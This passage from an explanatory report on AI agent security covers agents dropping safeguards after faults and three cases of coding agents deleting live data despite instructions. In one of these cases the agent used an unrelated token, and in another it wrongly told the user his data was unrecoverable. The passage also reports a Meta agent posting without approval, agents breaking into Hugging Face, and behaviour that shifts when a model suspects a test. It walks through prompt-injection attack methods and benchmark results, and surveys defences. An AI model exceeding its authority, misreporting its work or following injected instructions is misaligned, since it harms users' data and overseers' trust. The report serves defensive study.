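Models varied widely around this average. DeepSeek Flash kept the safeguard in all 36 runs where it had faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but only because it usually acted without one from the start (25 of 36 runs). Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the overall rates are a poor guide to current models. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in 2026, still lost protection more often when the safeguard failed than when everything worked, by 22.2 percentage points.

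A second experiment tested what makes detours more likely. When the safeguard failed once, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs. This rose to 16 runs with up to two failures and 20 with up to three. Another model, Qwen Plus, showed no such trend. Describing the error as a failure, an incomplete operation or an unknown result made little difference overall, and detour rates stayed between 30% and 34%. In 68 runs, agents kept planning unprotected actions after a verification tool correctly reported that the safeguard was not in place. Clearer error messages are therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

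Ma and colleagues also built a defence called ARGUS, which sits between the agent and its tools. The company sets conditions for each sensitive action. When the agent requests action a while the system is in state s, ARGUS works out which conditions are still open:

U = {o ∈ O(a, s) : there is no valid evidence for o}

ARGUS allows an action only if every condition that applies to it has been met. Switching to another tool doesn't change the conditions, because they apply to the action. The agent can, however, meet them in a different way. For example, if the backup service is down, the agent may copy the original file with an ordinary copying tool, as long as it does so before changing the file. If someone edits a file after a scan, the scan no longer counts.

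In a separate experiment, agents without this defence caused 97 losses of protection, while agents with it caused none in 576 runs. Ma and colleagues note that a correctly built gate should achieve this, and that the result does not cover tools that bypass the gate.

Agents can leave tasks unfinished when the gate blocks their actions. When the safeguard failed and the gate only blocked unsafe actions, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks and DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36. When the gate also explained which safe alternatives were available, GPT-4o mini completed 21 of 33 and DeepSeek Flash completed 35 of 35.

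The system also has to check permission immediately before the action, because permission can change after the agent has made its plan. In 112 scripted tests with outdated permission, a version of the system that did not recheck let every action through, and a version that did recheck blocked them all. In the shop's case, a manager's approval of a £20 refund should no longer count if the agent later changes the amount to £21.

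### Three deletions

In three cases, a coding agent deleted data that it should not have touched. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies, was making an app with Replit's coding agent. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer called Craig was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses stock-options data.

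| | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Claude Code, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during a code freeze | Do a routine task in the test environment | Repair copies and leave the working files alone |
| False belief | Possibly that empty query results meant something needed fixing | Deleting a storage volume would affect only the test environment | The script could not leave the test folder |
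| Credential | Normal access, which included the live database | A token found in an unrelated file | The agent's access to files on the developer's computer |
| Action | Ran a database command that wiped live records | Sent one request to delete the volume | Ran a script that deleted 55,550 files |
| Missing barrier | Separate test and live databases | A token with narrower rights, and a delay before deletion | Write protection for the working files |

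Lemkin described his case in a series of posts on X. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told the agent repeatedly not to change anything without permission. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty query results. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded. If he had accepted that answer, he would have permanently lost data that was recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

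The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, and took nine seconds. Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent came across credentials that did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database. The agent searched for a token that would let it send commands to Railway, the company that PocketOS rented its storage from, and found one that Crane had created to manage domain names. He had not realised that the token could also delete live data.

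On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Later reports disagree about the outcome. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, describes "significant data loss". Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that Railway recovered the database and all the customer's data. Financial Express reports that Crane confirmed the recovery. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, dates the recovery to two days after the deletion, but also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor.

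Smith instead says the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. Crane and Railway both reproduce the same single command, sent to Railway with a Railway token. They disagree on other matters and had no reason to agree on a false version of these events, so Smith's account is almost certainly wrong.

Crane and Railway disagree mainly about who should have prevented the deletion. Crane writes that every Railway token has unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens but admits that its website did not make the choice obvious. Crane also blames Railway for keeping backups on the same volume as the data. According to Abdelwahab, Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The recovery supports Railway's claim that another copy existed.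 But Crane could not see that copy, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

Railway's website waited 48 hours before deleting a volume, which gave people time to notice a mistake, but the interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied with what he calls a confession. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", meaning limited to the test environment. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself. Caution is sensible because the model wrote this text after the deletion, in answer to a question that assumed it had done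 something wrong. Syed and colleagues list such explanations as a known failure, since a model's stated reasons may not match the calculation that produced its action.

One of the rules the agent quoted also covered less than Crane suggests. It prohibited destructive commands in Git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asked for them, but it did not mention storage volumes. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's wider purpose, but a rule in a system prompt that names one kind of destructive command is a weak safeguard against the others.

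The Claude Code deletion is harder to check because the original Reddit post has disappeared. According to TechRadar, Craig had set up 11 repair jobs, and the first ten went well. For the last one, the agent had to clear out an old test environment. It contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location, in this case Craig's working files.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains why the script followed the junctions. Claude Code had written it to avoid symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but the script treated junctions as ordinary folders. In 103 seconds it deleted 7,332 files that were meant to be deleted and 48,218 that were not. A human programmer could easily overlook junctions too, and a brief review of the script might not have caught the mistake.

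The script also deleted most of the local Git repository. Git still had a list of 7,221 file paths but could no longer restore their contents, and Craig apparently had no copy on another computer. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi*, nobody has published a firm figure for how many files he recovered.

Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake and may make things worse. In this case the agent reported the damage itself, writing "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." The warning came after the files were gone, so it could only help limit further loss.

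Craig and Lemkin had both told their agents to leave live data alone, and Crane's agent was supposed to be working in a test environment. In each case the agent still had access to the live data. The instructions reduced the chance of an accident, but only restricting the agent's access could have ruled it out.

An agent can also do harm through an employee who trusts it. According to press reports from March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, which gave staff unauthorised access to company and user data for about two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. Limiting the agent's access to that data would not have prevented the incident, because an employee made the harmful change.

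### What a collection of accidents can show

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. So many cases are good evidence that such accidents happen beyond a few famous examples. Companies can also use the collection to test their own agents for the same failures.

Like the incidents in the OWASP list, the 188 cases cannot show how often such failures happen. Dramatic accidents, such as a database being deleted in nine seconds, are also more likely to become public than a hundred small refunds to the wrong people.

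Cyera also has a commercial interest, since it sells security products for AI agents and advertises the cases as "alarming". The cases may still be accurate, but Cyera has little reason to leave out doubtful ones. The collection includes only cases without an attacker, so it is not evidence that most damage from agents is accidental.

The record of each case also depends on who reported it. Anyone who relied on Smith's account of PocketOS would record a leaked Amazon key, and anyone who relied on the OECD summary would record a lasting loss of data. Some reports are wrong about which program was responsible. In a case discussed on Hacker News, a developer accused Claude Code of repeatedly destroying unsaved changes to his files. He later found that a tool he had built was resetting the folder at regular intervals. He published a correction, but a collection of cases assembled before then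 could have counted this one as an accident caused by an agent.

### Mistakes and exceeded limits

In these accidents, an agent may have misunderstood its situation or exceeded a limit it was given. It made a mistake if its action would have been acceptable had its belief been true. It exceeded its authority if its context contained a limit and it pursued its goal in a way the limit forbade. The remedy depends on which happened, because accurate information about which folders are real can prevent a mistake but helps little if the agent already has that information and acts against it.

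Craig's case was a mistake. The agent was allowed to delete the test environment, and its script contained a guard against following links elsewhere, but the guard was inadequate.

If the PocketOS agent's explanation is accurate, it deleted live data because it wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to the test environment. It also used a token that nobody had given it for this task, so it would have exceeded its authority even if it had deleted only test data.

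In the Replit case, the agent seems to have exceeded its limits, because Lemkin had stated the freeze clearly and more than once. But the only evidence of the agent's reasons is what it wrote afterwards. In the case of Yue's inbox, the limit was missing from the shortened conversation, so the agent no longer had it when it started deleting. It continued after she told it to stop, possibly because it ignored her messages or because the software did not pass them on in time.

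AI laboratories also found in 2026 that their own agents had exceeded their authorisation. One case involved a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. In another, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smith cites public reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the break-in and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

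A break-in on that scale is much harder to explain as an accident than deleting the wrong folder, because it takes many steps toward the same goal. A false belief could still have contributed to it. An agent assigned to attack a practice system may mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise.

The recovery study comes closest to separating the two explanations, because Ma and colleagues controlled the information the agents received. In 68 runs, agents received valid confirmation that a safeguard was missing and still planned to continue, so they did not lack this information. But the model may have prioritised the task over the safeguard or failed to connect the confirmation with its next action, and the agents' behaviour would look the same in both cases.

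A company can investigate its own accident by repeating the situation many times in a test environment with the agent's false belief corrected. If the PocketOS agent knew that the volume held live data and never deleted it in 50 repetitions, the false belief would be the likely cause. If it still deleted the volume in some of them, better information would not be enough. The company would also need to vary how it states the limit, since the result might depend on the wording. These tests require a complete record of the agent's context before the accident, which a confession written afterwards cannot replace.

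## How often attacks succeed, and what filters and training change

A company can use the same kind of repeated test to measure how often an attacker would take control of its agent. The result depends heavily on who attacks and how the testers count. In two tests of the same model on the same tasks, one attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time and a stronger one succeeded more than 90% of the time.

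### How a test is built

Testers could give the shop's agent a legitimate task, such as answering an email about a broken lamp. They plant an instruction in the email, for example to change the address on another customer's account. Afterwards, a program checks whether the customer got a correct answer and whether the address changed.

Testers need to check both how the agent handles the customer's request and whether the attack succeeds. An agent that refused to process any email would have an attack success rate of 0%, but the shop could not use it. An agent can also answer the customer correctly and still carry out the attacker's task.

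*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built on this plan, with 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

In most scenarios, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the target action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack from the user. An attack counted as successful only if every score was above 7. The researchers based that threshold on experience with earlier competitions, and a different threshold would have changed the number of successes.

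### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause, while an attacker who emails a shop knows much less. But participants could put text in only one place and could not respond to the agent within the same conversation. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability.

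That claim is too strong, because a more skilled attacker can succeed more often under the same rules. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections. In a copy of this competition, it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, where people had succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026).

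The success rate also depends on what testers count. The competition recorded 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The second figure is higher because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit.

### How repeated tries add up

An attacker rarely has to stop after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

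P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At 1% per try, an attacker who makes 100 tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

| Success per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The formula would give almost 100% for 200 attempts.

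One reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 35.6% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average is 17.8%, but after 200 tries the attacker has still succeeded in only half the scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model describes a similar computer-use test with 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, then 78.6% means that attacks eventually worked in 11 of them and failed all 200 times in the other three.

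In a conversation, an attacker can also build on earlier replies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes jailbreak tests on 15 models. GPT-5.4 failed in a low single-digit percentage of single-message tests but in nearly 25% of multi-message attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly with single messages but had the lowest failure rate of the 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. Single-message results might therefore mislead a company choosing a model for its support chat.

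A model's settings also affect how often attacks succeed. In the Cisco tests, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of the longer attacks, and turning on its reasoning mode cut this roughly in half. These tests measured forbidden answers rather than hijacked tools, but a company should still test its agent with the settings it will use with customers.

### From fixed attacks to public competitions

The first benchmarks for tool-using agents, now mainly of historical interest, used attacks that researchers had written in advance. InjecAgent, from 2024, tested 30 agents on 1,054 cases. Syed and colleagues report that an agent running on GPT-4 followed the planted instruction in roughly a quarter of cases, and more often when the attack text reinforced the instruction.

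AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents working tools for jobs such as email, banking and travel booking. It combined 97 ordinary tasks with attacks to make 629 security tests, and also measured whether agents still completed their tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and a separate attack detector lowered this to 8%. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare defences, but its original attacks are public and fixed.

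Competitions test agents against people who keep trying, rather than against fixed texts. For *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2025) invited the public to attack 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 30, led an agent to violate its policy, for example by giving access to data it should have protected. This low rate per attempt gave little protection, because most agents violated most of the policies within 10 to 100 queries.

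The later competition by Dziemian and colleagues focused on indirect injection and also required participants to make the agent's reply hide the attack. The 464 participants succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models ran with extended reasoning switched off. Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, so the models did not all face equally skilled or persistent attackers.

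Some attack templates worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. These templates make attacks easier, since an attacker who finds one can reuse it on other agents. They also make the total of 8,648 successes harder to interpret. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but two attacks that differed by one word would still have counted separately.

### Figures from the newest system cards

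AI laboratories publish their safety test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic and OpenAI both include a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competitions. The benchmark reuses successful attacks from those competitions.

Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, had a success rate of 0.1% after one try, 0.7% within 10 and 1.0% within 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% within 15 tries for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

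These results do not show which company's model is safer, because the tests in the two cards used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its special protections against injection, but with classifiers that could pass a request to an older model. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled.

Results for the same model can differ between versions of a benchmark. In July, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Claude Opus 5. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. The increase is probably mainly because Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

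In OpenAI's own tests, attacks succeeded much less often. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attempts by a user to override higher-priority instructions. If each indirect injection independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

The largest differences in Anthropic's card come from changing the attacker. Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade and let it make 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions trained on the scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. The filter in the last column inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

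| Model and measure | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, successful attempts | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Opus 5, scenarios with a success | 27 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, successful attempts | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1, scenarios with a success | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |

On both models, the filter stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. The filter would greatly help a company whose agent faces a few opportunistic attacks, but it would help much less against a determined attacker who can keep trying.

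In the stronger test of Fable 5.1, a classifier meant to stop people using the model for hacking sent about 64% of the requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests rather than the 2,826 that Fable answered itself. Fable may be less resistant than this suggests, because the classifier had diverted the requests that looked most like hacking, and the rest may have contained weaker attacks. The test also shows that a safeguard against one danger can increase another. A company should test the whole product, including any model that takes over when a safeguard blocks the usual one.

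Attacks succeeded much less often in other tests. In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1. In 110 browser scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and never with the full set of safeguards. However, Anthropic had developed the browser attacks against an older model, so they were not tuned to Fable or its safeguards. Also, if the 110 scenarios are a random sample, zero successes is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios.

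Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the new model more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that is more cautious when it suspects a test could resist injection better in tests than in a company's mailbox.

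### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on its own research into real products. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

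With k = 5, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the original 21 models. After PromptArmor added another model, success rates ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. The rate was 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. Each of those two figures has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

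PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises the benchmark partly by how often its attacks succeed against leading models, so it has an incentive to select attacks that work. Selecting attacks this way is reasonable for building a hard test, but it makes the results a poor estimate of how often ordinary attacks succeed.

Several of these tests include GPT-5.6 Sol, and its results show that a single percentage means little without details of the test that produced it. The figures for OpenAI's internal tests come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

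| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal | Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
| OpenAI, internal | Indirect injections | 3.77% of attempts |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Indirect injections from public competitions | 27.0% within 15 tries |
| FrontierBreach | Attacks on enterprise tasks | 33.3% with k = 5 |

These figures don't measure how likely a company is to suffer a breach, as TechRepublic points out for OpenAI's results. That likelihood also depends on how often attackers try, whether their text reaches the agent and what the agent can do.

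### Input classifiers

A classifier scans text before the agent reads it and estimates the probability that the text contains an injection. If the probability is above a threshold, the software blocks the text, removes the suspicious part or sends the text to a person for review. A company can add a classifier without changing the model, and the classifier can scan emails and tool results as well as customers' messages.

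A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless text. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of them attacks. A classifier that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would stop nine attacks and about 100 harmless emails. More than nine in ten flagged emails would be harmless, so the employee who checks them might soon start releasing them without reading them carefully.

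To get past a classifier, an attacker needs text that looks harmless to it but still makes the agent act. EchoLeak did this with manually written instructions addressed to a human reader. Software can also search for such wording. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite injections with a small number of queries. The classifier PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks succeeded.

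### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes outside text so that the model can recognise it throughout. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to do this:

- **Delimiting** puts a marker before and after the text. An attacker who guesses the closing marker can write it himself, so that his instructions seem to come after the untrusted part.
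- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words. The mark is then present in every sentence, including the attacker's.
- **Encoding** converts the text into a code such as Base64. It no longer looks like instructions, but only a capable model can read it reliably.

In each case, the system prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. Hines and colleagues reported that spotlighting reduced attack success on GPT models from more than 50% to less than 2%, with little effect on the quality of the models' work. A company can add spotlighting with a few lines of code.

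But the mark only shows the model where text came from. An attacker can still get the model to follow an instruction in marked text, for example by presenting it as a step the user's task requires.

Warnings in the system prompt have the same weakness. Fu and colleagues found that general security warnings gave coding agents little protection against hostile error messages. Rules that prohibited specific operations stopped many more attacks, but also made the agents refuse a considerable number of legitimate tasks. A similar rule might make the shop's agent refuse any address change that a customer requests by email.

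### Structured queries

StruQ, short for "structured queries", adds training to the idea of marking. Chen, Piet and colleagues presented it in *StruQ* (2024). It has two parts:

1. The software puts the company's instruction and the outside data in separate sections, using special markers reserved for this purpose. It deletes these markers from the data, so an attacker cannot fake the start of a new instruction section.
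2. The developers train the model on examples in which the data section sometimes contains an instruction. The correct answer in training carries out only the instruction in the proper section.

Only the first part resembles a parameterised database query, because ordinary code protects the boundary there. The second part depends on the model following the boundary, which it has learned to do only from examples.

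StruQ stopped nearly all the hand-written attacks in its developers' tests. It was much weaker against an automated search that used the model's internal calculations to find effective strings of characters. It also suits the shop's agent less well than a program that applies one instruction to one document, because the agent receives both a customer's request, which it should follow within limits, and tool results, which it should not obey at all. A company can use StruQ only with a model that it can train itself or that someone has already trained to work with it.

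### Training on an instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy, such as OpenAI's ranking of system, developer, user and tool, has more than two levels. The training examples include conflicts between levels, and training rewards the model for following the higher-level instruction. Good examples also include harmless lower-level instructions, because a model that learned to ignore all lower-level instructions would no longer help customers.

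The main difficulty is finding enough different attacks for training. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, an attacking model, to find them. According to Help Net Security, GPT-Red trains at the same time as several defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, and the defenders earn one when they resist the attack and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

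An early version found a method called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which presumably imitates the model's own reasoning. It worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol after further training. OpenAI also reports that the newer model does not refuse legitimate requests more often. A company that uses the model gets this protection without extra work, but cannot inspect the training or repeat it for its own tools.

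GPT-Red also attacked an office vending machine run by an AI agent. After practising in a simulation, it made the live agent cut the price of one item to $0.50, offer an expensive new item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. An attacker who can build a copy of a company's agent could practise the same way.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which shows that the training worked against the attacker used in it. This is weaker evidence about other attackers, and the model did much worse in tests by Gray Swan and PromptArmor, which used indirect injections. Training on a larger collection of attacks does not necessarily help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the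 same attack many times.

Other developers are training models against attackers that adapt. *CoDeL* (2026) proposes a defence that develops alongside the attacks on it, and cites two more 2026 defences designed for adaptive attacks, SecOPD and CoPA. The value of these defences to a company will depend on how well they work against attackers not used in training.

### What adaptive attackers did to published defences

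Two studies from 2025 examined what happens when the attacker knows the defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, published by Zhan, Fang and colleagues at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, tested eight defences, including classifiers, warnings, separation of data from instructions and additional training.

The researchers designed an attack for each defence. For a classifier, they searched for text that the classifier was less likely to flag and that also made the agent carry out the attacker's action. All eight defences failed, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. The agents ran on small open models, and the attacker could use the models' internal calculations. An outsider cannot do this with a commercial model such as GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages do not apply to such a model. The study still shows that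 the defences had looked stronger than they were because earlier attacks were not designed to get past them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including spotlighting, StruQ and several classifiers. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the original evaluations of most of the 12 reported attack success close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

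Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of automated attack. Some calculated which changes to the text would help most, others learned from rewards, and others used a language model to rewrite failed attempts. The researchers also organised a competition in which people attacked the defences, and the participants succeeded in every scenario, including those that automated methods had not solved.

The study is strong evidence against relying on any one of these defences, because it covers different designs and many attackers. It does not show that they are useless, because its attackers had far more time, computing power and feedback than most criminals would have against a particular shop.

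A more recent defence is Anthropic's filter against injected tool results. In published tests with Shade, a strong attacker trained by Gray Swan, the filter reduced successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged. An attacker who also practised against the filter might succeed more than 12.80% of the time.

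### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders can argue that an imperfect filter is still useful. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. If a defence lowers the success rate per try from 50% to 1%, the average number of independent tries needed for a first success rises from 2 to 100.

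This helps most when the company notices failed attacks. Suppose each failed try has a chance d of getting the attacker caught and blocked. The chance that he succeeds before this happens is:

P(success before being caught) = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each failed try has a 5% chance of being detected and stopping the attacker, an attacker who succeeds in 50% of tries would eventually get through about 95% of the time, compared with about 17% for one who succeeds in 1% of tries. If nobody looks at failed attacks, even the weaker attacker eventually succeeds, provided they can keep trying.

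The argument is weaker when attackers can practise elsewhere. They may be able to buy the same assistant, refine an attack on their own account and send the victim only the version that works. The company would then see one attempt instead of 100. AutoDojo's small query budget also suggests that attackers can refine an attack with few queries.

Attackers can also spread the effort of one attack across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could affect every agent that summarises it.

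Making attacks more expensive therefore helps a company more when its agent offers little to steal. Finding a new attack could easily cost more than the price of one lamp. But if the agent can open every customer's account, one successful attack might cover the cost of thousands of failed ones.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* concludes more broadly that prompt injection in an agent with tools is a problem of authorisation rather than content. On this view, the company should focus on which actions the agent may take, whatever text it has read. Designs such as CaMeL and Progent do this, but the paper notes that researchers have mostly tested these newer defences against fixed attacks too. It therefore includes an adaptive test of Progent, which controls the tools an agent may use.

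## Limiting what an agent is able to do

A company that treats prompt injection as an authorisation problem assumes that its model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions or make a mistake. It uses ordinary software to limit the damage, for example by blocking any refund larger than the price of the order.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, suggests two measures for comparing agents. The "effective blast radius" is the harm an agent can still do with all enforced controls in place. The "maximum completed effect" is the worst thing it can finish before it needs another, independent decision. Both were large for the shop's original support agent, which could open every order, take over any account and perhaps pay out any sum.

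### Least privilege for the support agent

The shop can reduce both measures with five kinds of limit. The sums here are examples.

| Limit | What the shop does | Largest loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | The refund tool accepts only an order number and a reason from a fixed list, and the shop's software looks up the customer and the price | A full refund for an order that does not qualify |
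| Read-only access | The order tool can read the current customer's orders but not change them | Disclosure of that customer's order history |
| Short-lived credentials | Each task gets a token that opens one customer's records for ten minutes | Anything the token allows in those ten minutes |
| Spending limits | The payment system stops the agent's refunds at £500 a day | £500 for each day that nobody notices |
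| Separate test and live systems | An agent under test works on invented orders and has no login for the live database | Any harm the live agent can do |

With all five in place, a hijack that lasted a three-day weekend could cost the shop at most £1,500 in refunds. The agent could still make false promises to customers.

OpenAI recommends enforcing each limit as close as possible to the harm it should prevent. A refund limit therefore belongs in the payment system, where it still applies if an attacker gets around the agent's own software. But someone can use up a £500 spending limit with false claims, which makes honest customers wait.

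A limit on the amount also does not restrict what a payment commits the company to. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which was not part of the agent's task.

Short-lived credentials are most useful against theft. If Drift's tokens had expired within minutes, the thieves would have had much less time to copy data. They help less against a hijacked agent, which already holds a valid token. To shut down an agent, the shop has to stop it and cancel its token separately, because ending a task may leave the token valid and cancelling the token does not stop work already under way.

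A company can also limit how much data an agent moves. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for shared supercomputers that monitors which files an agent opens, which servers it contacts and how much it sends. The system throttles or stops an agent that breaks its limits. It checks about once a second, so some data may leave before it reacts.

### Meta's Rule of Two

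Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a quick test of whether an agent has too dangerous a combination of abilities. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

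An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously; it needs human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but also covers agents that change things without leaking data.

The shop's support agent has all three properties, so the shop would have to remove one. With A and B, the agent could read messages and orders, but only draft replies and refunds. With A and C, it could answer general questions and open support tickets, but not see customer records. With B and C, it could send delivery notices based on the shop's own data, but not read customers' messages.

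An agent can sometimes change configuration within a session. In Meta's example, an agent first searches the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Saved memory could undermine this kind of separation. If an agent saves an outsider's text to memory in one session and reads it in the next, the later session has property A even if nobody sends the agent a message.

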